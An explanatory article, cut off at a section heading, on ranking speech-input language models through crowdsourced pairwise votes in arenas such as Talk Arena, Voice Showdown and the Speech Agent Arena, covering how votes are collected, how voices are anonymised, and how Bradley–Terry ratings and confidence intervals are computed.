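# Ranking speech-input language models by crowdsourced pairwise votes, and the biases of those votes

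## What are speech-input language models, and why rank them by votes?

A speech-input language model is a language model, or a system built around one, that answers spoken requests. The voice modes of ChatGPT and Gemini are the best-known examples. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch. Researchers have not settled on a name for these systems. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) found that the field uses "spoken language model" for several quite different designs, and other papers use the term "large audio model".

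Several public leaderboards rank such systems by votes. A person gives the same request to two anonymous models, compares their answers and votes for one. A platform that ranks models using many of these blind comparisons is called an arena, and each comparison is called a battle.

### Two architectures

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who was thinking of buying brine shrimp and asked an assistant, "What should I know before I get them?" There are two main ways to build a system that answers spoken questions like this.

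In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a language model writes a reply to the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud if the user is to hear it. Each later stage works only from the previous stage's output. The parts often come from different companies. Li and colleagues tested a cascade that joined OpenAI's recogniser Whisper to Meta's language model Llama 3. Deepgram, a speech-software company, sells a voice agent that combines its own recogniser and synthesiser with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, according to the *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models.

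An end-to-end model processes speech without an intermediate transcript. An encoder converts the sound wave into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and an adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then generates its reply, either as text or as units of sound that a decoder turns into audio. Arora and colleagues give three reasons to prefer this design: errors in a cascade compound from stage to stage, running several systems in series takes time, and a transcript omits some of the information in speech.

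A transcript leaves out paralinguistic cues, which are everything a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, emphasis, pace, age or accent. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a study from the voice-AI company Hume AI, uses the example "I'm fine". An assistant can carry on with its task if the user says this lightly, but that would be a poor response to a slow, strained voice, which may signal distress. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a cascade that passes on only the transcript must treat the two speakers alike.

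People do not always find these cues easy to use either. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) had a synthesiser speak 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions each, then asked listeners which of two replies suited the version they heard. Guessing would give 50%. The median listener scored 63%, though one of the researchers scored 100%. The median rose to 90% in longer conversations where the user's mood changed partway through. The artificial voices may have made the single sentences harder to judge than real speech. Still, one sentence out of context seems to be weak evidence of how somebody feels.

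End-to-end models also don't necessarily use the vocal information they receive. Ayllon and colleagues gave 15 voice systems, ten end-to-end and five cascades, the same scenarios once as audio and once as a transcript, and human raters scored the replies. On nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with the audio than with the transcript and ten did worse. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better with the audio and five did worse. Nine systems switched direction between the two sets, and there were too few scenarios to conclude with confidence that any particular system responds to tone.

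Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a way to say when the audio ought to matter. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct answer, and write *I*(*A*; *Y*) for the amount of information that the audio carries about the answer. The "acoustic surplus" of a task is then

*I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*).

Where it is close to zero, the transcript suffices, and an end-to-end model should behave just like a cascade containing the same language model. To test this, Billa paired Whisper with the language model used in each of three end-to-end systems and compared their answers item by item. One of the systems, Ultravox, behaved much like its matching cascade. When both got the topic of a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Both also misheard "a mountie" as "Amante" in a quiz question, lost the clue pointing to Canada, and answered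 New York instead of Toronto. Qwen2-Audio differed considerably more from its cascade. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the tasks. These are small or older models, and current ones may well behave differently.

The cascade is therefore a serious competitor, and which design looks better depends heavily on what people ask. *AzeroS* (2026) compared published systems on two benchmarks and found that most end-to-end models were well behind cascades on VoiceBench, which tests how well they follow spoken instructions, but ahead on AIR-Bench, where emotion and speaking style count. If an arena's users mostly ask questions that can be answered from the words alone, it will rarely test this strength of end-to-end models.

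The newest products blur the distinction. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-Live, in which a voice model listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate text model in the background. GPT-Live has no fixed turns, where a turn is one user utterance and the reply to it. This makes it awkward to evaluate in arenas, because most of them compare two replies to the same utterance.

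### Reading the answer or hearing it

Arenas also differ in whether voters read or hear the answer. In speech-in text-out, which the data company Scale AI calls "Dictate", the user speaks and reads the reply. In speech-to-speech, the user hears it instead. A numbered list with bold headings is more tiresome to hear than to read, and a spoken reply can lose votes because of its voice or delay, even if the words are good. Li and colleagues' participants read every answer, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o lost votes as a result, because OpenAI had tuned it for speaking.

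Scale keeps a separate leaderboard for each mode. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as of 18 March 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash shared first place in Dictate, where people read the answers, but neither appeared in the speech-to-speech table. Three models appeared in both tables, in the same order: OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni and OpenAI's GPT Realtime. GPT Realtime trailed Qwen by 125 rating points in Dictate and by 38 in speech-to-speech, where people heard the answers. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, GPT Realtime was still behind Qwen in Dictate but slightly ahead in speech-to-speech, by a margin too small to be sure of.

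Part of that shift may come from Qwen getting worse rather than GPT Realtime getting better, since Qwen lost in speech-to-speech mostly because of how it sounded. All three models also replied in the wrong language far more often in speech than in text, although the input was the same kind of audio in both modes.

A speech-to-speech model can also behave well without having one of the best voices. In the Hume AI tests, GPT-Realtime-2 came a close second at responding to a hesitant or fearful "yes", but it missed the top five for natural-sounding speech, where a Deepgram cascade came first.

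### Why not use a test with an answer key?

Most evaluation of speech systems uses static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that a program scores against reference answers or criteria. The usual measure for transcription is word error rate, the number of words that a system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For emotion recognition, the program compares the system's label with one that human annotators chose. The MELD dataset, for example, uses lines from the television series *Friends* and seven possible emotions. In question-answering tests, the system receives a recording and the program compares its answer with a stored one.

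Developers can run such tests cheaply, many times a day, but the tests become less informative once developers fit their models to them. Ayllon and colleagues silenced names and numbers in benchmark recordings and checked whether speech recognisers would correctly write down the missing words anyway, which would show that they had learned the test. Using this and three related checks on 11 recognisers, they found signs in most of them that developers had fitted the model to the benchmark.

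A deeper difficulty is that much of what people say to an assistant has no reference answer. Someone asking about brine shrimp could reasonably want three sentences or a page, and a good reply might start with the tank, the food or the salt. *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026), the launch post for Scale's arena, puts the share of conversational or open-ended prompts at 81% and concludes that only human preference can score them. The figure matches the sum of three categories in Scale's technical report: chitchat (40%), open question answering (33%) and brainstorming (8%). The conclusion goes a little far, since some of the open questions surely involve facts that one could check. But a fact-check would not settle which of two correct answers is more useful, and for chitchat there is nothing to look up.

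People can choose between two answers without deciding what a score means. Hume AI instead asks people to score each answer, mostly on five-point scales. Each rater must decide what a four means and apply that standard consistently, and raters' standards differ, so Ayllon and colleagues needed a statistical model to correct for each rater's habits. Li and colleagues call choosing between two answers a "simple decision", and add that it avoids a ceiling, because voters can still prefer one of two answers that would both earn full marks on a scale.

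A vote for A over B does not record whether A was marginally better or B was gibberish. Collecting more votes only partly fixes this, because the Bradley–Terry model, the usual method of turning votes into ratings, uses how often one model beats another. A model that everybody finds slightly better wins just as often as one that everybody finds far better. The vote also does not record why the voter preferred A. Li and colleagues invited their voters to explain their choices and got an explanation 44.9% of the time. Scale asks speech-to-speech voters whether the losing model misheard, answered poorly or sounded worse, but leaves those replies out of the rating.

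### From telephone lines to voice assistants

Engineers were collecting people's opinions of speech long before there were assistants to rank. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, set out procedures for judging telephone connections in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1993), or P.80. These covered both conversation tests and listening tests. In the simplest kind, Absolute Category Rating, listeners rate what they hear on a single quality scale. This yields the "mean opinion score", which the testing company FORCE Technology still offers its customers. The successor standard, P.800 (1996), has the same title and remains in force. Its main addition was Comparison Category Rating, in which listeners compare two samples and grade the difference from "much worse" to "much better". This pairwise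 test recorded the size of the preference, which arenas mostly do not.

Today's arenas are modeled on Chatbot Arena, a text-based site that opened in May 2023 under LMSYS, a group with members from several universities. A visitor types a prompt and receives two anonymous answers. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can then vote for either answer, call the battle a tie or reject both answers as bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after the site's first months, and a year later *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above three million.

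Talk Arena brought the idea to speech. Its launch post, *Talk Arena* (10 December 2024), names Chatbot Arena as the inspiration and reports a first 5,000 votes on five models from about 359 paid participants. The later study by Li and colleagues has 7,500 votes on six systems. People spoke their own questions, read the answers, and liked the cascade of Whisper and Llama 3 best. Two academic projects then compared spoken replies, but used prepared recordings as input. *S2S-Arena* (2025) used 19 human annotators and AI judges, and *MTalk-Bench* (2025) extended the method to conversations of several turns.

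Scale AI opened Voice Showdown in March 2026, 15 months after Talk Arena, but called it "the first preference arena for voice AI models". Scale has a better claim to being the first to take battles from conversations that people were already having, across many countries and more than 60 languages, and to include a spoken mode. Talk Arena recruited its voters in the United States and showed them text.

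The Speech Agent Arena followed on 24 August 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), participants hold a live conversation with each of two anonymous systems on an assigned scenario, such as ordering takeout, and then choose the one they preferred. If the scenario requires an action, the arena also records whether the system carried it out. End-to-end models and cascades are ranked together. The highest-placed cascade in the announcement, from the speech company ElevenLabs, was fifth. A cascade had placed first in Talk Arena, but the two arenas used different models, tasks and output modes.

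Artificial Analysis also runs an arena with a confusingly similar name that ranks speech synthesisers. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena*, visitors play two audio samples and vote for the voice they prefer. Both samples come from the same text, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* explains, so the votes don't assess the quality of what is said. Of all these arenas, it is the closest to the old telephone tests, which also held the words fixed and judged only the sound.

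## How is a vote collected when the question is spoken?

A voice arena has to record people's speech, and if the replies are spoken too, voters must listen to them one after the other. Talk Arena, Voice Showdown and the Speech Agent Arena differ most in where the request comes from. Talk Arena's participants made up a question on the spot, Voice Showdown's users asked questions they were going to ask anyway, and the Speech Agent Arena's participants act out a situation that the organisers wrote.

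### Talk Arena: one question, two written answers

A participant in Talk Arena opened a web page, pressed record and asked a question. Li and colleagues told people to try anything they would expect a voice assistant to handle, but gave no examples, to avoid steering them towards uses the researchers found interesting. The site then displayed written answers from two anonymous systems in random order. In the published screenshot, the recording lasts eight seconds and both answers explain the abbreviation "ASR" (automatic speech recognition), one in two sentences and the other in one. Below the answers are buttons for "Model 1 is better", "Tie" and "Model 2 is better".

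Voters could explain their choice in an optional box, by typing or speaking. The researchers offered speech because earlier work had found that people give far more detail when they can talk. 44.9% of users gave a reason. These explanations may over-represent battles where the reason was easy to put into words.

The voters came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies. Li and colleagues accepted only people who had a working microphone and said they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and they balanced the pool by gender. Six systems make 15 pairs. The researchers recruited 50 participants for each pair, or 750 places in all, and each participant could cast ten votes, which makes 500 votes per pair and 7,500 in total. Only 484 people filled the 750 places, so many of them must have taken part more than once.

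Participants received $2.50 for ten votes, with a guaranteed minimum of $15 an hour. At that rate, each vote should take about a minute, including the time to think of a question, record it, read two answers and choose. The votes cost only roughly $1,875 in basic pay, but giving every pair the same number of votes becomes expensive as an arena grows. Eleven models would make 55 pairs and need 27,500 votes.

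Participants also had little at stake, since someone who must invent ten questions in ten minutes may not need any of the answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they collected "top-of-mind" uses from paid participants.

### Voice Showdown: a comparison inside a conversation

Scale collects its votes inside ChatLab, an app where people can talk to models from several companies for free. It first offered the app to its own annotators, who label data and rate answers for AI developers. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that more than 500,000 annotators had access and roughly 300,000 had sent at least one prompt. Scale opened a public waitlist on the day of the report.

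Suppose someone is using ChatLab to plan a holiday with GPT-4o Audio. They usually get one reply to each question, but on fewer than 5% of voice prompts, the app also sends the recording to a second model and asks the user to compare the two replies without naming the models. The user's current model, which Gosai and colleagues call the "in-flow" model, is always one of the two. In effect, each comparison tests whether the user would have been better off with a different model at that point in the conversation.

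The app doesn't start battles on prompts shorter than five seconds, or on filler such as "okay", "got it" and "thanks". Scale would learn very little from comparing two replies to "thanks". But the five-second rule also excludes some real requests, since it takes only about two seconds to ask what the weather will be tomorrow.

In Dictate, the user reads the two replies side by side. In speech-to-speech, the app plays one reply and then the other, and displays a transcript of each. Users must hear at least three seconds of each reply before they can vote. That is enough to notice the wrong language or an irritating voice, but rarely enough to hear a full answer, so a hurried user can still vote based on the opening words and a glance at the transcript.

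The user can choose the left reply, the right reply, "both good" or "both bad". Scale counts either of the last two as a tie, worth half a win to each model, so the ranking does not distinguish two good replies from two bad ones.

Because the user has already chosen one of the two models, Scale can't simply draw pairs at random. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the solution for Showdown, the text arena whose methods Voice Showdown extends. The software first draws a pool of pairs, favouring those where another vote would be most informative. If a pair has received *N* votes so far and the estimated variance of its win rate is *V*, its chance of selection is proportional to

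√(*V*/*N*) − √(*V*/(*N* + 1)).

This is roughly how much one more vote should reduce the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If two pairs have the same variance, one with ten votes is about 30 times as likely to be picked as one with 100. The software then looks for a user who is already talking to one of the two models.

That second step makes popularity matter again, because a model that few people use will rarely be anybody's current model. Such a model can still appear as the opponent, and in the text arena battles were spread more evenly across models than users' own choices were. At the time, GPT-4.1 was by far the most popular model.

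### Why vote carefully?

In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Scale's product manager Janie Gu called participation in Showdown "voluntary and unpaid" and said the attraction is free access to expensive models. Gu (2025) says in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that users can opt out of all battles or skip individual ones.

In the text arena, users can skip a battle only before they see either reply. If they could skip afterwards, they would probably skip the battles that were hardest to judge, and the models would look further apart than they are. Scale also verifies the arena's users and allows each only one account, which makes it harder for one person to vote under several names.

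VentureBeat reported that after a vote, Voice Showdown switches the user to the model they chose for the rest of the conversation. This gives ChatLab users an unusual incentive to vote carefully, since a careless vote could leave them with the worse assistant. Critics of Chatbot Arena have complained that some visitors cast throwaway votes, which may be because a visitor who clicks at random loses nothing.

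Scale AI's own description of the text arena makes switching models optional. After the vote, the app reveals both models' names, continues the conversation from the winning reply, and encourages the user to switch to the winner, but the user "is not forced to change models". After a tie, the conversation continues from the current model's reply. For the voice arena, Gosai and colleagues say only that a battle "simulates a model-switch scenario". Scale may have made switching automatic for voice, or VentureBeat may have simplified the process.

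Either version gives users some reason to vote carefully, because later replies build on the one they choose. The incentive is weaker if they can decline to switch, and it disappears if they have no more questions. Users who don't want to compare the replies can also declare a tie. The incentive is a sensible design choice, but VentureBeat doesn't report how much it improves the votes, so its effect is unknown.

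Automatic switching may also change what people vote for. A user who prefers one model's answer but finds the other more pleasant to talk to has a reason to vote for the second. This isn't necessarily bad, since most people care more about which assistant they use than about one reply, but it is a slightly different judgement from which answer is better.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a text-based study, monitored effort more directly. A small AI model checked each conversation for one-word messages, repeated copy-and-paste and other signs of lost interest, and gave the participant feedback. This can improve the conversations people judge, but a participant could write thoughtful messages and still vote carelessly.

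### The Speech Agent Arena: the same call twice

Artificial Analysis screens and pays participants from an outside supplier and assigns them a task. Its *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives one example in full, in which a new patient books a dental check-up.

The participant plays Joanne Mitchell and receives a date of birth, a phone number and a member number. Joanne has to give the member number, ask for Tuesday at 9:30am or, if that slot is taken, book the earliest available morning, and then have the receptionist read back the day and time.

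The model plays Alex, the receptionist at a clinic called Brightwater Dental. Its written instructions include the opening hours and rules such as confirming a new patient's registration before booking, keeping replies short and staying in character. During the conversation, it can call software functions, known as tools. One looks up Joanne's record, another checks which slots are free and a third makes the booking.

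The first model answers the phone by naming the clinic and offering to help. The participant then calls again as Joanne, attempts the same booking with the second model, and votes only after both calls. Artificial Analysis' four demonstration calls for this scenario last between two minutes 12 seconds and three minutes 10 seconds, so a single vote can take around five minutes of conversation.

Fifteen of the arena's 35 scenarios need tools in this way. In another of these fifteen, the caller orders two different pizzas and a side for delivery while keeping the total under $45. Artificial Analysis checks separately whether the model completed the task in these scenarios. In the other 20, the model can answer from its instructions alone, as when the caller asks a swimming pool about its Sunday hours, family prices and towels.

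Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* requires a "forced overall preference", so participants must choose one of the calls and cannot declare a tie. Every five minutes of work therefore produces a winner, but people who noticed no difference have to guess. If they guess evenly, the average win rate is the same as if each model had received half a win, but the result is noisier and hides how often people had no preference. If they tend to choose the more recent call, the votes will favour whichever model comes second more often.

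Assigning the task means that models face the same scenarios, so one can't gain just because its users asked easier questions. But a participant told to book a dentist appointment doesn't need one, and so has less reason than a ChatLab user to care whether the answer is good.

The two calls can also take different courses. One receptionist might immediately offer Wednesday morning while the other first asks for a date of birth, and the caller will respond differently to each. The caller has also had practice by the second call. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* warns that separate conversations can diverge until a fair comparison becomes impossible. In that study, each message a participant typed went to both models at once.

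That solution would be hard to use on the phone, because both receptionists would talk at once and the caller couldn't sensibly answer two different questions with one sentence. Even in text, a message that responds well to one model may make little sense as a response to the other. The assigned scenario limits this problem in the Speech Agent Arena, since the caller has the same goal and details both times. Scale avoids most of it by comparing two replies to one recording after the same conversation, but this means judging only one reply from each model at a time.

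### Hiding a model that has a recognisable voice

Blind voting is meant to stop people from favoring models from companies they like. When answers are written, hiding the model's name mostly prevents this, although small clues can remain. Language models generate text in chunks called tokens, and different models divide words differently. If text appeared one token at a time, an attentive user could in principle learn to recognize a model by its pattern. Talk Arena therefore displayed text one character at a time.

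Sound is harder to disguise, because a ChatLab user who has spent ten minutes talking to an assistant will probably recognise its voice within a few words and know which of the two replies came from the current model. Scale therefore changes the voice during the battle. Most voice products offer several voices, and Scale treats each combination of model and voice as a separate candidate, with 52 at launch. When it sets up a battle, it excludes the voice the user has selected, so the current model must answer in another of its voices. Scale also matches the two models' voices by gender.

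Gosai and colleagues tested for remaining favouritism by adding a term to their ranking formula for whether a reply came from the user's current model. The estimated effect was close to zero in speech-to-speech, and they conclude that changing the voice works. But the estimate was also only 0.01 in Dictate, where there was no voice to change. An effect of that size would move an otherwise even contest by about a quarter of a percentage point. The speech-to-speech result therefore fits another explanation equally well, that ChatLab users may have little loyalty to their current model, whether or not they recognise it. Scale would need to run some battles without changing the voice to tell which explanation is right.

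Opposite tendencies could also cancel out in the average, if some users favour a familiar assistant and others are tired of it. The rule excludes only the voice selected at the time, so a user who tried Grok last week may still recognise it when it appears as the opponent.

Changing the voice also means that users vote on a slightly different product from the one they were using, since their current model loses the voice they chose and presumably like. Scale accepts this drawback because it gives each model a single rating across all its voices.

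Participants don't come to the Speech Agent Arena from a conversation with one of the models, and every model answering the dental call introduces itself as Alex. The models are also instructed not to break character, even if the caller asks whether they are an AI, which should stop them from naming their makers. Participants could still recognise a model's voice if they complete many rounds or use one of the products at home.

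### Why ask for reasons only after the vote?

All three arenas also invite or require some explanation of the vote. Scale's speech-to-speech users can mark the losing model for mishearing, a poor answer, worse sound, or several of these, and users in both modes can add comments. The Speech Agent Arena asks additional preference questions and lets participants report problems with listening or language. Neither Scale nor the Speech Agent Arena counts these answers in its main preference rating.

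The categories can overlap. One of Scale's users mentioned a job interview with a company called Quest Management and received information about risk management. The model had apparently misheard, but the answer was also useless, so the user could reasonably have marked both faults. Counting the marked faults therefore can't cleanly separate errors in speech recognition from errors in reasoning.

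Asking for reasons can also change the vote. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, which compared speech synthesisers in ten Indian languages. Raters listened to two voices reading the same sentence and chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". The software permanently locked that choice before showing six more questions, on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, background noise and "hallucinations" (skipped words or unintended sounds).

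The researchers wanted to avoid overloading people and to prevent them from rationalising their choice. Suppose a rater instinctively prefers A, but then marks B as better on four of the six questions. If the rater could still change the overall vote, they might switch it to B to be consistent. The vote would then depend on which six questions the researchers happened to ask.

Locking the vote stops raters from changing it as they give their reasons, but a rater who has already chosen A may feel inclined to mark A as better on everything. Anand and colleagues trained a program to predict the overall choice from the six answers, and it was right 86.1% of the time in languages absent from its training data. They take this as evidence that people apply stable criteria across languages, but it could also partly reflect raters justifying a choice they had already made. Asking some people the six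 questions without an overall vote would help distinguish these explanations.

Scale's procedure may be more exposed to this, because Scale asks users only what was wrong with the losing reply. A user who chose the better of two good replies has to find fault with the other, and the winner's faults are recorded only if the user writes a comment.

### What happens to the recordings?

Collecting speech creates a privacy problem that typed prompts mostly avoid. The *Talk Arena* launch post points out that a recording can identify the speaker, and that someone could use it to train a model to imitate their voice. The public site therefore stored only votes at launch. In the paid study, Li and colleagues recorded participants with their consent, masked the recordings with noise to make the voices less recognisable, and planned to release them only to researchers who asked.

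Secrecy can also protect the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses only 35 scenarios, and a developer who knew them all could tune a model to handle exactly those calls. The company therefore keeps the instructions and tools private for every scenario except the dental booking. Scale's users keep asking new things, but a developer with enough of their votes could still learn what they tend to reward. Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the Showdown ranking, or any similar data collected in the previous 60 days.

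These are good reasons, but they make the rankings harder to check. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish participants' recordings or transcripts either. An outside researcher who suspects that people voted for a pleasant voice over a correct answer can't listen to the calls to find out.

### The three procedures side by side

The last entry for Voice Showdown is based on the assumption that the privacy rules Scale published for the text version of Showdown also apply to voice.

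| | Talk Arena (paid study) | Voice Showdown | Speech Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who votes** | 484 people from Prolific who had used AI chatbots | Users of Scale's ChatLab app | Screened participants from an outside supplier |
| **Who chooses the task** | The participant | The user, in the course of their own chat | Artificial Analysis, from 35 scenarios |
| **Length** | One question and one answer from each system | One prompt, at any point in a conversation, and one reply from each model | Two live calls, of about two to three minutes each in the demonstrations |
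| **Output mode** | Text | Text in Dictate; speech with a transcript in speech-to-speech | Speech |
| **Ties** | Yes | Yes, as "both good" or "both bad" | No |
| **Pay** | $2.50 for ten votes | None, but free use of the models | Yes |
| **What is kept private** | Recordings, except for masked copies that researchers can request | Votes, and similar data for at least 60 days | Recordings, transcripts and the details of all scenarios but one |

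## How do votes become a ranking, and how firm is it?

Talk Arena, Voice Showdown and the Speech Agent Arena rank models using Bradley–Terry, a statistical model from 1952 that estimates each competitor's strength while allowing for the opponents it met. They use it because the simplest ranking, by share of battles won, would penalise a model for meeting strong opponents. In Voice Showdown, the opponents are far from random because the user's current model always takes part.

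### From votes to strengths

Give each model *i* a positive "worth" wᵢ, and suppose that in any battle its chance of winning equals its share of the two models' combined worth:

P(*i* beats *j*) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

Now write each worth as an exponential, wᵢ = e^βᵢ, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by it. The result is the usual form of the model:

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

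The number βᵢ is model i's strength. Two equally strong models each win 50% of the time. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so only the differences between strengths matter.

To estimate the strengths, Li and colleagues set *y* to 1 if *i* won a battle, 0 if *j* won and 0.5 if the voter declared a tie. They then looked for the strengths that maximise the log-likelihood, a sum over all votes:

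L(β) = Σ [*y* log σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) + (1 − *y*) log σ(βⱼ − βᵢ)].

These are the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The slope of L with respect to βᵢ is the sum of *y* − σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) over model *i*'s battles, and at the maximum this slope is zero. So each model's expected number of wins under the fitted strengths equals its actual number, with ties counted as half. A model that won every battle would need an infinite strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that the fit also fails if the models form two groups with no battles between them.

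Counting a tie as half a win loses some information. A model with 60 wins and 40 losses scores 60%, and so does a model with 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses, although no voter preferred an opponent to the second model.

The model assumes that differences in strength add up, which means that odds multiply. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 60:40, or 1.5, each time, so A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. That is a win rate of 2.25/3.25, or 69%, even if no battle has paired A with C.

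Now suppose A and C do meet 100 times, and A wins only 55. No three strengths can reproduce all three results. The best fit spaces the models evenly and predicts 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C. Each prediction is wrong by five percentage points, but a leaderboard would list A, B and C in order without showing these errors. Chance could explain the mismatch with 100 votes per pair, but almost certainly not with 500 per pair, as in Talk Arena. In that case, A might have a weakness that C exposes, or people might have asked different kinds of question in the battles between A and C.

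### Why most arenas no longer use Elo updates

The best-known rating system, Elo, comes from chess and changes the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K*(*S* − *E*).

Here *S* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *E* is the win probability implied by the two old ratings, and the constant *K* sets how far one result can move a rating. *MTalk-Bench* starts every speech model at 1000 and uses *K* = 4. If two models rated 1000 meet, the winner gains two points and the loser drops two. If a model rated 1100 beats one rated 900, it gains only about one point, because its *E* was 76%. If it loses, it drops about three.

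If *K* is large, the last few votes can reorder the ranking, but if it is small, a new model needs many votes to reach its correct rating. With *K* = 4, a new model that is really 200 points better than its opponents needs about 140 votes to gain the first 100 points.

Chatbot Arena began with Elo. Chiang and colleagues found that the ratings varied considerably, tried to tune *K*, and for a while combined the results of 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023 they switched to a Bradley–Terry fit of all the votes at once. Recent games should count for more in chess because players improve and decline, but the order of the votes shouldn't matter for a fixed version of a language model. An arena also has all its past votes in one place, so it can fit them together.

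The ranking assumes that models stay fixed, but companies host most of the voice models in these arenas and can change them without notice. When Chatbot Arena began to rate two versions of GPT-4 separately, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. Chiang and colleagues weren't sure whether people really preferred the older version, or whether its votes came from a time with different users and weaker opponents.

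### Reading a gap between two ratings

Fitted strengths are small decimals, so arenas stretch them to resemble chess ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

One unit of β is then about 174 points. An arena's operators also have to choose where the scale sits, usually by fixing the rating of one anchor model. Gosai and colleagues fix Qwen 3 Omni at 1000 in both of Voice Showdown's tables, while Artificial Analysis fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000 in the Speech Agent Arena. GPT-Realtime-1.5 has 920 points in Voice Showdown, but this doesn't mean that it did worse there, because the two scales have different anchors. TTS Arena, which ranks speech synthesisers, instead centres all its ratings on 1500, according to its *Ranking*.

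Gaps that look large on a leaderboard often reflect modest preferences. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ("Minimal" setting) 46 points ahead of GPT-Realtime-1.5, which corresponds to winning about 57% of battles. GPT-Realtime-2.1 ("High" setting) was 10 points ahead of Deepgram's cascade, which corresponds to winning about 51%.

Telling such win rates from a coin toss takes many votes. If a model wins a share *p* of *n* battles against one opponent, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is roughly *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This interval excludes 50% once

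*n* > 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − 0.5)².

The table applies the formula to four gaps, ignoring ties. The third column assumes that the observed win rate equals the true one. By chance, the observed rate will be lower about half the time, so an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about twice as many votes.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Votes for an interval that excludes 50% | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
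|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 46 | 56.6% | 220 | 450 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 | 90 |

At around five minutes per vote, 4,600 votes in the Speech Agent Arena would take nearly 400 hours of conversation. Most of its models have had between 650 and 820 battles. Spread evenly over 20 opponents, that is about 33 to 41 per pair, so no pair is likely to have the 220 direct votes needed to confirm a 46-point lead. The ranking therefore depends mostly on indirect comparisons through shared opponents. These are reliable only to the extent that leads add up, meaning that model A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

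### Intervals and shared ranks

Li and colleagues measured the uncertainty in Talk Arena with a bootstrap. 10,000 times, they drew a random sample of the real votes, of the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ratings. A model's confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its ratings. Artificial Analysis instead uses the shape of the log-likelihood, which measures how well the ratings fit the votes, near its maximum. A rating is more certain if the fit gets worse quickly when the rating changes. In September this gave intervals of about ±27 points for most models. Artificial Analysis publishes a model's rating only after 100 appearances, and only if the interval is no wider than ±75.

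Arenas differ in how they turn intervals into ranks. Scale AI counts the models whose intervals lie entirely above a given model's interval, then adds one to get that model's rank. On Voice Showdown's speech-to-speech table, Grok Voice (1024) and Qwen 3 Omni (1000) share third place because their intervals overlap, with Grok's starting at 1012 and Qwen's ending at 1015.

This rule is cautious, since overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Grok and Qwen would be level only if Grok's rating were too high and Qwen's too low. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap between the ratings is about √(12² + 15²), or 19 points. The gap is 24 points, so a direct test would probably separate them.

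The company Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, now gives every text model its own rank plus a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that all the models' intervals allow. Artificial Analysis also publishes a range of ranks, but its ranges are narrower. In the September table, each range covers exactly those rivals whose rating falls inside the model's own interval, which ignores the uncertainty in the rivals' ratings. The range for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal is therefore first place only, although its interval overlaps with that of the same model's "High" setting. Under Arena's rule, its range would be first to second.

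The problem is clearest with the anchor, GPT-Realtime-1.5. Its rating is 1000 by definition, so its interval has zero width and the table ranks it third, with no range. Gemini's High setting, just above it, is ranked "2-3". But if Gemini could be third, GPT-Realtime-1.5 could be second.

TTS Arena ranks its synthesisers by the lower end of the interval, so a new model cannot reach the top on a few lucky votes. This also means that a good new model starts too low.

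### Choosing which pairs to compare

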